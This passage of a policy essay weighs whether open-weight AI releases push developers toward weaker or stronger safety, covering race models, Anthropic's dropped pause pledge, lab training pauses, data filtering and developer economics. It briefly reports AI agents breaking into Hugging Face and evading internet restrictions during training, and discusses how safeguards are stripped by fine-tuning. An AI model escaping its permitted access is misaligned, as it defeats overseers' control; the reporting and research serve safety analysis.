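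Armstrong and colleagues do not treat published weights at all. Their teams can't share anything, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the race leaves out misuse by people who download a model. Open release would plausibly change several of its quantities, though:

| Quantity | Plausible effect of open release | Effect on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's lead | Shrinks a lot if the leader publishes, and much less if a follower does | Higher |
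| Number of teams | Rises, because newcomers can start from published weights | Usually higher |
| Spread of capability (µ) | Falls if many teams build on the same weights | Higher |
| Enmity | Falls if losers can use the winner's model, but may rise if a release helps a hostile state | Lower or higher |
| Knowledge of rivals | Rises, because anyone can test the model | Usually higher |

Most of these changes point towards more danger, which is the best theoretical support for the claim that open release makes developers less careful. But the effect depends on who publishes. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from followers, and publishing a model does not make a follower more capable. Other teams can use the weights to catch up with the follower, but this brings them no closer to the leader than the follower already was. The leader's margin shrinks only if its nearest rival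 learns more from the release than the leader does, or if outsiders improve the published model faster than the leader improves its own.

### Who would open a model during a race?

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models openness as a move in the race. Laboratory i ends at position pᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ, where dᵢ is the position it would reach alone and aᵢ runs from 0 if it keeps its model closed to 1 if it opens it fully, with open weights in between. If it opens, outsiders' bug fixes, improvements and goodwill add δᵢ. What it learns from each rival j that opens adds Δⱼᵢ. Since the winner takes everything, each laboratory tries to maximise the difference between its own position and its best rival's. It therefore opens if doing so would raise its own position more than it would raise the highest position among its rivals, which a different rival may then hold.

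Suppose laboratories A, B and C would reach 10, 9 and 5 points alone, and opening its model would add 1 point to any laboratory's own score. If A or B opened, the other would gain 1.5. If C opened, A would gain only 0.2 and B 0.3, because C has little to teach them. C then moves from 5 points behind the leader to 4.2, so it opens. A stays closed because opening would cut its lead over B from 1 point to 0.5. B also stays closed, because opening would put it 1.5 points behind A instead of 1.

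This matches the pattern of 2026, in which trailing developers publish and leaders mostly don't. The effect on the leader also seems small, since A leads B by 0.9 instead of 1 after C opens. A's safety level would fall by a tenth if it were proportional to A's lead, as in the two-company example. If A had learned more from C than B did, A's lead would have grown.

I chose these numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. Mladenovic and colleagues also leave safety out of the race. They define a socially desirable outcome as the one with the most total scientific progress, so an outcome they count as better could be more dangerous.

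### When would two rivals slow down?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government's help. Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

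In the simplest version, the risk has a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

1. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe pace.
2. If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
3. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

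With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. A rate of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster per period, so these firms tolerate a lot of danger before they slow down. Between the limits, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, because a rival that always races would take the lead.

Secrecy makes it harder for rival firms to keep to a safe pace. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If it secretly works at full speed, it will have a lead equal to three months of full-speed work by the time its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can observe work inside a laboratory. Published weights are a poor substitute because they reveal a model only once it is finished.

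Neither firm can publish its weights in this game, but changing the game's parameters shows roughly what open release would do. If free copies of a rival's model hurt a firm's profits more than a paid rival would, β rises. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first limit from 0.5 to 0.25, so the firms could sustain pacing at a lower level of danger. If outside researchers use open weights to speed up safety work, g rises, which also favours pacing. But a third developer that ignored the arrangement and overtook both firms would expose everyone to its risks. If it stayed behind, it would add no danger, because the game counts only the risk from the most capable AI. Someone who accepts the security case would reject that simplification.

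*How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion about profit with a simpler argument. Customers pay a closed developer only for the value its model adds over the best free one. Suppose a closed model is worth $15 a day to a customer and a new one would be worth $20. If the best open model is worth $10, the upgrade earns the developer an extra $5 a day. If an open model worth $17 is about to appear, the upgrade earns only $3 a day from then on, so the developer has less reason to build it.

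But without the upgrade, the developer would then earn nothing, and a company with large debts might well see that as a reason to hurry. A commenter on the post adds that governments race for strategic reasons, and a lagging government could take a good open model as a sign that it can still catch up. So open models may reduce companies' motive to race while increasing governments' motive.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

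Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer loosening a safety commitment because of its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments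 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: it often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic did not blame open-weight models in either the policy's explanation or the announcement. The phrase about weak protections could apply to developers whose safeguards anyone can remove, but the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic during a pause were other closed laboratories, because the best open-weight models trailed the closed leaders by several months.

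The change is also weak evidence about testing. Anthropic now promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, and plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. It gave up the promise to stop but kept a weaker version, a set of commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The appendix for these commitments is still in Anthropic's July 2026 revision.

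In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A race to the bottom could spread this way even without open weights, with each retreat making the next one easier to defend.

### The pauses of August and September

Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work anyway. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models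 after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. OpenAI's pauses around that time suggest that strong open-weight followers don't always push the leaders into cutting corners. The timing of the pauses fits incidents at the company much better than it fits these releases. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's game, each incident probably raised OpenAI's own estimate of λ and so made slowing down more appealing.

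However, the pauses are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. They were partial, and a two-week pause uses up only about an eighth of a four-month lead. OpenAI might have paused for longer if it had had no rivals. The pauses also concerned training and the control of agents, whereas the claim is mainly about testing before release. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how long each closed model spent in testing, and whether that time fell after strong open-weight releases but not after strong closed ones.

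### Closed laboratories race each other too

In the games modelled by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, teams race even though none of them shares its work. Employees of AI laboratories describe a similar situation. In July 2026, 1,324 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. Willison summarises their worry as intense competitive pressure combined with AI that speeds up AI research. In September, Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and the heads of other leading American AI firms soon supported him. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

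If every developer stopped publishing weights, the leading closed laboratories would still be one another's closest competitors. I therefore think competition in general explains the choices made in 2026 better than open release does. Open-weight developers may add to the competitive pressure, but there is little evidence that they started it.

Open releases could matter more if the leading laboratories agreed to slow down together. Suppose these closed laboratories stopped improving their models for a year, while developers six months behind kept improving theirs at the leaders' old pace. Those developers would catch up after six months. If they also published their weights, anyone could build on a frontier model, and the laboratories would find it hard to keep to their agreement. Followers that learn by distilling the leaders' models would slow down too, so the agreement might last longer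 than the six-month gap suggests. A closed follower would also strain the agreement, but it would not help so many newcomers reach the frontier.

### When refused users go elsewhere

The claim about safeguards is easier to support, because a refusal protects people only if the refused user doesn't get the same help elsewhere. If a closed model turns away 100 people who want to do harm and 60 of them get what they want from a laxer model, the refusals stop 40. If a better lax model appears and 90 succeed there, the refusals stop only ten, even though the closed model's developer has changed nothing.

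Safeguards can lose much of their effect without any developer lowering its standards. This would become a race to the bottom only if developers responded by loosening their own safeguards. The pressure to do so would come mainly from legitimate customers. Developers would not want to lose customers like Hugging Face's security team, which turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse an attack.

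A company can keep such customers without weakening its safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include exemptions for trusted users, and the company says it will keep or strengthen these protections. That is some evidence against a race to the bottom in biology, at least at one company. It doesn't show how many malicious users already go elsewhere. Commey suggests that providers record how many users move to substitute services. Without such records, a developer can't tell whether a refusal stopped someone or only sent them to a competitor.

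A lax model attracts users whom other models have refused, whether it is open or closed. The provider of a closed model might later agree to tighten its safeguards, but a lax open-weight model stays available permanently.

### When governments point abroad

*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, warns that the United States is losing ground to China because of fear of open-source AI. It notes that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. If users can download such a model, a rule that stops American developers from publishing similar ones may do a lot of harm and protect few people.

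Suppose two countries are deciding whether to restrict the release of models above some level of capability. Restricting costs a country 40 in lost benefits. If both restrict, each avoids harm worth 100. If only one does, each avoids harm worth 30, because most users simply take the other country's models. The table shows what one country gains:

| | The other country restricts | The other country doesn't |
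|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 60 | −10 |
| It doesn't restrict | 30 | 0 |

Each country should restrict if it expects the other to restrict, and publish if it expects the other to publish. Both outcomes are stable, much like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Both countries prefer the outcome with restrictions, but neither has assurance that the other will restrict. If each country gives up 80 by restricting instead of 40, assurance is no longer enough. Restricting together would then bring each country only 20, and each would do better by publishing while the other restricts.

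People who value open weights highly will therefore see a harder problem than people who think the weights bring little benefit. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence "to avoid a race to the bottom". Harmonised rules would help in the first version of the example, but in the second, countries would also need a way to enforce them.

None of this shows that governments have relaxed rules because of foreign open-weight models. Officials may cite those models to justify decisions they made for other reasons. Anthropic describes a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, and a government with those priorities might resist regulation even if every foreign model were closed. The argument about foreign models also applies only to rules that restrict which models people can get. A rule that makes laboratories secure their computers or contain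 their agents during tests still prevents accidents at home, whatever people can download from abroad.

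## Can open release set off a race to the top?

In a race to the top, each party raises its safety standards to match or exceed the others'. In AI policy, the phrase is closely tied to Anthropic, whose *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident that it would go well. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the company's strategy was that since powerful AI was coming anyway, careful laboratories had to be at the frontier, where competition on safety would push rivals to raise their own standards. Rivals can copy a safety policy from its published text, so this kind of race doesn't require anyone to publish weights.

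Many rivals did adopt similar policies. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a company names a dangerous level of capability and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches that level. But Dubach warns that similar policies don't prove Anthropic's influence, since pressure from regulators could also have produced them. The dates fit both explanations, since Anthropic published its policy in 2023 and Zhang credits the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a meeting of governments and companies, with making such policies standard. He adds that their effectiveness remains largely untested. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause suggests that a company others copy can also lead them to lower their standards.

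There is a separate argument that publishing weights raises standards in itself. It relies on four mechanisms:

| How standards might rise | What this needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find faults | Testers with skill and chips, and a developer who corrects the next version | The same fault in one version after another |
| Developers share safety tools and tests | Tools that rivals can use and choose to install | Rivals ignore them, or developers share them just as well without publishing weights |
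| Testing before release becomes the norm | Public, comparable tests, and some cost to developers who skip them | Developers who skip the tests lose nothing |
| Buyers choose models they can inspect | Buyers who can judge safety and will pay for it | Buyers choose on price, or prefer models that refuse less |

### Do developers repair what outsiders find?

Researchers have learned a lot about safeguards from open weights. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open models directly. For example, they found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Developers of closed models can use such findings to improve their own training, though attackers can read them too.

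It is harder to show that developers act on outsiders' findings. A month after CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help to develop exploits, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. A month may have been too short to fix this, and Z.ai may not consider it a fault, because it wants security professionals to use its models. If it doesn't, scrutiny can't raise the standard until the developer agrees something needs fixing. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, accept that the benefit of outside scrutiny is "not automatic" and depends on people having the skill and coordination to act on findings.

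Sharing tools has a better record. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a written safety policy, and published them too. According to Thinking Machines, the winning team in a cyber defence contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for bugs, and that the company claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

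But Z.ai could run those scans without publishing any weights, much as Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Open weights help when recipients need to alter a tool or keep it on their own machines. Even then, a classifier protects only the services whose operators choose to run it.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company says Inkling is not among the most capable models at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

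The company tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in three ways. First, its staff examined the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, each paired with an innocent request that looked similar. Second, four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Third, the company fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst capabilities. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

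The fine-tuning study is good evidence that a testing practice can spread. OpenAI had attacked its own gpt-oss in this way eleven months earlier and published the method. Thinking Machines, a competitor, used the method and credits OpenAI with the framework. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of a third developer, now propose a standard that would make such worst-case tests a necessary step before any open-weight release at the frontier.

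But only a way of testing spread, not a limit on acceptable risk. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models that were already available, so its test has the same weakness as other marginal-risk tests: the least careful of the strong developers sets the limit for everyone.

Thinking Machines also proposes staged release. Vetted defenders would first use a model through a monitored service, and some would then get permission to fine-tune it there. Vetted safety researchers would have access to its internal workings, and the general public would have monitored access before the developer published the weights. At each step the developer would "choose the most open option the evidence supports", which might mean never publishing the weights.

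This describes a plan for future models more than how Inkling was released. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were available at launch, while Inkling-Small's had to wait for testing. By the end of July the company had released both. It admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It also has a commercial interest in the middle stages, because its main product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning models that the company hosts.

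### What the makers of four other models have shown

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, delaying it for two weeks while security partners had early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The hacking scores that Z.ai published help defenders see what is coming and also advertise the model, but they measure skill and are little guide to how well the safeguards work.

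AISI and CAISI have supplied some of the public evidence on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Buyers can learn from their results what the models can do, but not which dangers Moonshot and DeepSeek checked for before release. The results therefore can't show whether pre-release testing has become the norm among Chinese developers.

Hedlin uses Meta's Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, as an example of one that fits on a personal device. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its general safety framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. That admission is useful, but a framework describes what a company intends for its models in general, and a buyer of Muse Glimmer would need that model's test results.

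To compare developers fairly, an outsider would need to know, for each release, which dangers the developer tested for, whether it attacked its own model by fine-tuning, who else had access, and what result would have stopped publication. Thinking Machines has disclosed most of this for Inkling, but it has not yet said what result would have stopped publication.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

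Neither testing nor refusal training removes dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. OpenAI mildly filtered gpt-oss's training data, which made no substantial difference to the model's ability in biology, but other researchers have filtered more thoroughly.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without a filter. The filter searched each document for terms connected with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The strict version dropped the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

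The filtered models scored much lower on the biology that O'Brien and colleagues used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, but no lower on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material through fine-tuning, in which each step is one small update of the weights. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also left the filter's effect intact, although it undid the safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after training. This matters to a hospital that adapts a model for its own use and doesn't want to weaken its safeguards by accident.

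O'Brien and colleagues also found several limits:

- **Supplied information.** When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of the filtered models, the models used it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no defence survived fine-tuning and supplied text together.
- **Behaviour.** Filtering works on specialist facts. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic, perhaps because a model needs some acquaintance with bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.
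- **Persistence.** The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone able to run 100 can probably run more. They expect that finding good training data will be the harder part for an attacker. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

The limit on supplied information is less serious than it looks, because someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. But the model would still help someone who doesn't understand the passage.

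Whether data is the obstacle depends on the field. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins' properties and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect was larger in bigger models. But the removed data is public, and fine-tuning on it restored most of the lost ability at low cost. That cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because training on some families of viruses did not readily make the models better at predicting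 the properties of others.

Other researchers are trying to make filtering more precise or harder to reverse. Harmless documents often contain an unwanted passage, so dropping whole documents wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, supplement filtering by periodically training the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. They tested this on medicine, a convenient stand-in for knowledge that developers would actually want to remove. Stronger suppression can also make the model worse at the material it is supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

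All of these models are much smaller than the ones in dispute. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion weights, about 100 times as many as the largest model O'Brien and colleagues trained. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a capable model could infer the facts that a filter removed, and small models are poorly suited to testing this.

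Filtering training text also seems less promising for hacking than for biology. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the new model's improvement to later training, in which it practised on cyber tasks. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented that improvement. Finding flaws in software is also so close to ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model worse at programming.

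### Would safer American models raise the standard?

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. He argues that the country has the researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it is better placed than others to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. New safeguards would then spread worldwide with each American release. The United States could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If both countries published frontier models, they could make comparable promises. Without such models of its own, the United States might seem to be proposing safety rules only to hold back China's industry.

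The argument works best for honest users. A company choosing between two cheap models may well take the one that customers can't easily manipulate. But a criminal will take whichever model helps him most, and he can keep using his downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 after a safer American model is released. American safeguards would hinder him only if the American model were well ahead of the permissive ones, or if Chinese developers adopted the same methods.

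Chinese developers might adopt American safeguards for biology. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data is cheap, few customers need that knowledge, and a pandemic would harm China too. Countries had a similar reason to make nuclear reactors safe, because an accident harms the country that runs the reactor. Chinese developers have less reason to copy American restraint on hacking, because much of the harm from misuse would fall on foreigners. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and promotes that ability.

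Hedlin's plan would also be much safer if research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning succeeded before the releases began. Such safeguards exist only in small experiments, yet American developers would have to publish models more capable than China's to lead the open-weight market. If the safeguards on those models failed, the releases would give attackers better help than they had before.

He proposes three ways to pay for it. First, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Second, agencies that benefit from running their own models would give preference to secure American open-weight ones. Third, closed laboratories would sell other American developers the right to distil their models. Distillation rights would improve capability more than safety, because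 a closed model's outputs could reintroduce knowledge that a developer had filtered out of its training data. A developer that filters its own documents would therefore have to filter data from other models too. Thinking Machines, for example, already used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training.

### Why pay for safety that a user can remove and a rival can omit?

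Suppose a developer's filter would stop 70 of 100 people who want its model's help with a biological attack. If the best unfiltered rival model is six months behind, the filter protects the public for about six months. If the rival model is already as capable, most of the 70 will use it from the first day, and the filter will achieve very little even though it costs the developer the same amount.

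Safeguards against misuse matter most in the strongest open-weight model and much less in weaker ones. They are also worth more when rival developers use them too, so a developer that expects its rivals not to may decide that the effort is pointless.

One reply is that filtering costs little. If it adds 1% to a $100 million training run, the developer pays $1 million. The developer may also lose customers who need the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. Some laboratories are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that they can remove before release. A developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to customers it has checked, although Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale.

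Casual users can download a model whose safeguards somebody else has already removed. This weakens another argument for removable safeguards, that the effort of removing them keeps casual users out. Safeguards should instead be judged by how hard they are to remove for the first person willing to try. Filtering the training data is harder to undo than refusal training, at least where the missing data is hard to find.

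Buyers will pay for some kinds of safety. A shop wants a chatbot that strangers can't trick, and a school wants one that responds well to a pupil who mentions self-harm. These customers have no reason to remove such safeguards, so open release does little to weaken them. But they gain almost nothing when a model lacks information about viruses, because that safeguard protects other people. Some buyers prefer fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did when it needed a model that would analyse an attack. Competition for customers can therefore improve protection for users without improving it for everybody else.

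A developer may still pay to protect outsiders if a disaster would hurt its other business. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines does not aim to make money from Inkling and earns its revenue from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater. Those customers might leave if someone used Inkling to help carry out an attack. A developer with little else to lose has less reason to be careful. It may also be hard to prove which model an attacker used.

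Hedlin's promised payments would reward protection that buyers won't fund, but only if the government tested each model after a skilled team had tried to strip its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If it tested only the version the developer delivered, it could spend billions of dollars on refusals that someone removes within a week of publication.

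## Why do developers open or close their models?

Thinking Machines can afford to give Inkling away because it earns its money from fine-tuning. Other developers also publish weights for commercial reasons, and most of them sell other products or services.

A developer that trails the leaders has few paying customers to lose by publishing its models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains that Chinese laboratories first published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Alibaba used to offer its largest Qwen models only through an API. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses that it stopped restricting them because they weren't good enough to compete with the best closed models.

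Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies run it on their own computers, so it can reach more users than the developer could serve alone. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that outside hosts with their own chips can spread K3 much further, while Moonshot goes on selling its own subscriptions and API. American export controls limit the chips Chinese laboratories can buy, which makes outside hosting more attractive to them.

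Some companies want models to be cheap because they sell complements, products that people use together with models, such as chips, cloud computing and applications. When models cost less, customers have more to spend on these products. Alibaba publishes Qwen and charges for running it on its cloud, and IBM does much the same with its Granite models. Outsiders may also improve a published model or build tools for it. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026. Most are probably of no use to Alibaba, but they mean that many programmers know how to work with Qwen.

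A developer that keeps its weights private avoids price competition from other hosts. It can also stop rivals from building on a model it paid to train, and it keeps some control over misuse. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons matters most, since withholding a model looks the same whether the motive is safety or profit.

### Harvest, defend or dominate

A developer may open its model, close it and then open it again as its customers become harder for rivals to win over. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using an economic model with three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model from the start, and a deployer adapts that model into an application for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer can switch.

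The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. Adapting the incumbent's model for an application of quality Q costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), so openness makes adaptation cheaper. But the deployer can also reuse some of what the incumbent published to adapt the entrant's model. The more people use the application, the more the deployer learns about the incumbent's model in particular. If k is the strength of this learning, the deployer stays with the incumbent in the second period when kQ is at least η.

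The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee and open the model more, so that the deployer uses it heavily, learns a lot and stays.

In one of their illustrations, Xu and colleagues set the deployer's revenue per unit of use at 5, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, c at 1 and the highest possible openness at 1.5. Their formulas then give these results for three strengths of learning:

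| | k = 0.10 | k = 0.20 | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy for the incumbent | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Application quality, first period | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Application quality, second period | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Users' total gain | 103.8 | 29.5 | 106.6 |
| Users' total gain if the law requires full openness | 103.8 | 103.8 | 103.8 |

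Under a law that requires full openness, the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so it charges the high fee while it can. The law changes nothing at k = 0.10, because the incumbent was already fully open. At k = 0.20 it more than triples what users gain. At k = 0.26 users lose about 3%, because the incumbent switches from the low fee to the high one and the application is much worse in the first period. Society as a whole also loses more in the first period than it gains in the second, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

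The trap is small in this example. Users lose only when k is above about 0.258, and the analysis covers values up to 0.267. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with the entrant's model too. Many of Vercel's customers changed much of their model mix within a month, which suggests that a good deal of experience carries over.

A subsidy for using AI models can backfire in a similar way. It sometimes leads the incumbent to switch from Dominate to Defend, restricting openness and raising its fee by more than the subsidy. The deployer then pays more per use, even after the subsidy.

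The model leaves out misuse. It also assumes that the underlying AI models are equally capable however much money their developers expect to make, so we can't use it to predict whether an openness rule would discourage anyone from training the next AI model.

### What happens when the law rewards openness

Laws are more likely to reward openness than to require it. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer would respond. In the paper, the developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pays a penalty if it stays below a legal threshold. The penalty can represent the cost of the duties that open models avoid. A specialist company then fine-tunes the AI model and shares the revenue with the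 developer.

By opening up, the developer gives up some of that revenue and pays to document and release the model. In return it gains reputation and no longer bears the full cost of hosting. It meets the threshold only if the penalty is at least

p = θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

where α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain and c is the cost of hosting. Suppose that θ and δ are both 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, and that fine-tuning adds very little. A model with a performance of 1 then needs a penalty of 0.67, and a model with a performance of 5 needs 3.35. (In the full model the two companies bargain over δ, so it would shift with the rule.)

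If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all. Between these extremes, opening a weak model can benefit both companies because the specialist improves it so much, while opening a strong one helps the specialist at the developer's expense.

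An exemption for open models will therefore tend to attract developers of weaker models, who have less to lose by publishing them. A security official might be content with that, but an official who wants the public to have the best models would have to offer a much larger reward. Qiu and colleagues leave the safety risks of higher performance out of their analysis, though they acknowledge that regulators must also consider them.

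### Meta's change of course

Meta helped popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023, at first only to approved applicants. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it gave up little by letting others use Llama for free. Outsiders built Vicuna and Alpaca from Llama, and Qiu and colleagues say both models performed better than the original.

Meta kept publishing Llama's weights through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people can use only through Meta's applications and an API. The smaller Muse Glimmer has open weights.

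Meta's closed model, Muse Spark, doesn't fit the idea that developers release their weights when they are behind. In July, Interconnects ranked its updated version sixth among leading developers' best models, below the open-weight Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Meta may have closed it to protect revenue from the API access it now sells, or because it hoped to catch up and didn't want to help its rivals. Safety may also have played a part. Meta still signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, and a company can consistently believe a country needs open models while keeping its own best one closed.

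### OpenAI's two lines

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 out of caution about misuse. Its later flagship models stayed closed, even when it released gpt-oss in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use that model commercially.

gpt-oss suited both of OpenAI's possible motives. It was weaker than the closed o3 on most of the tests of dangerous abilities, so it was safer to publish, and a weaker model would also take fewer customers from the flagships. Google follows the same pattern with its Gemma and Gemini models.

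Outsiders could learn more from a case in which the motives conflict. A good example would be an old flagship model that open-weight rivals have overtaken. Publishing its weights would add little risk, so a developer that still withheld them would presumably be protecting sales or trade secrets.

### Do open weights starve the frontier?

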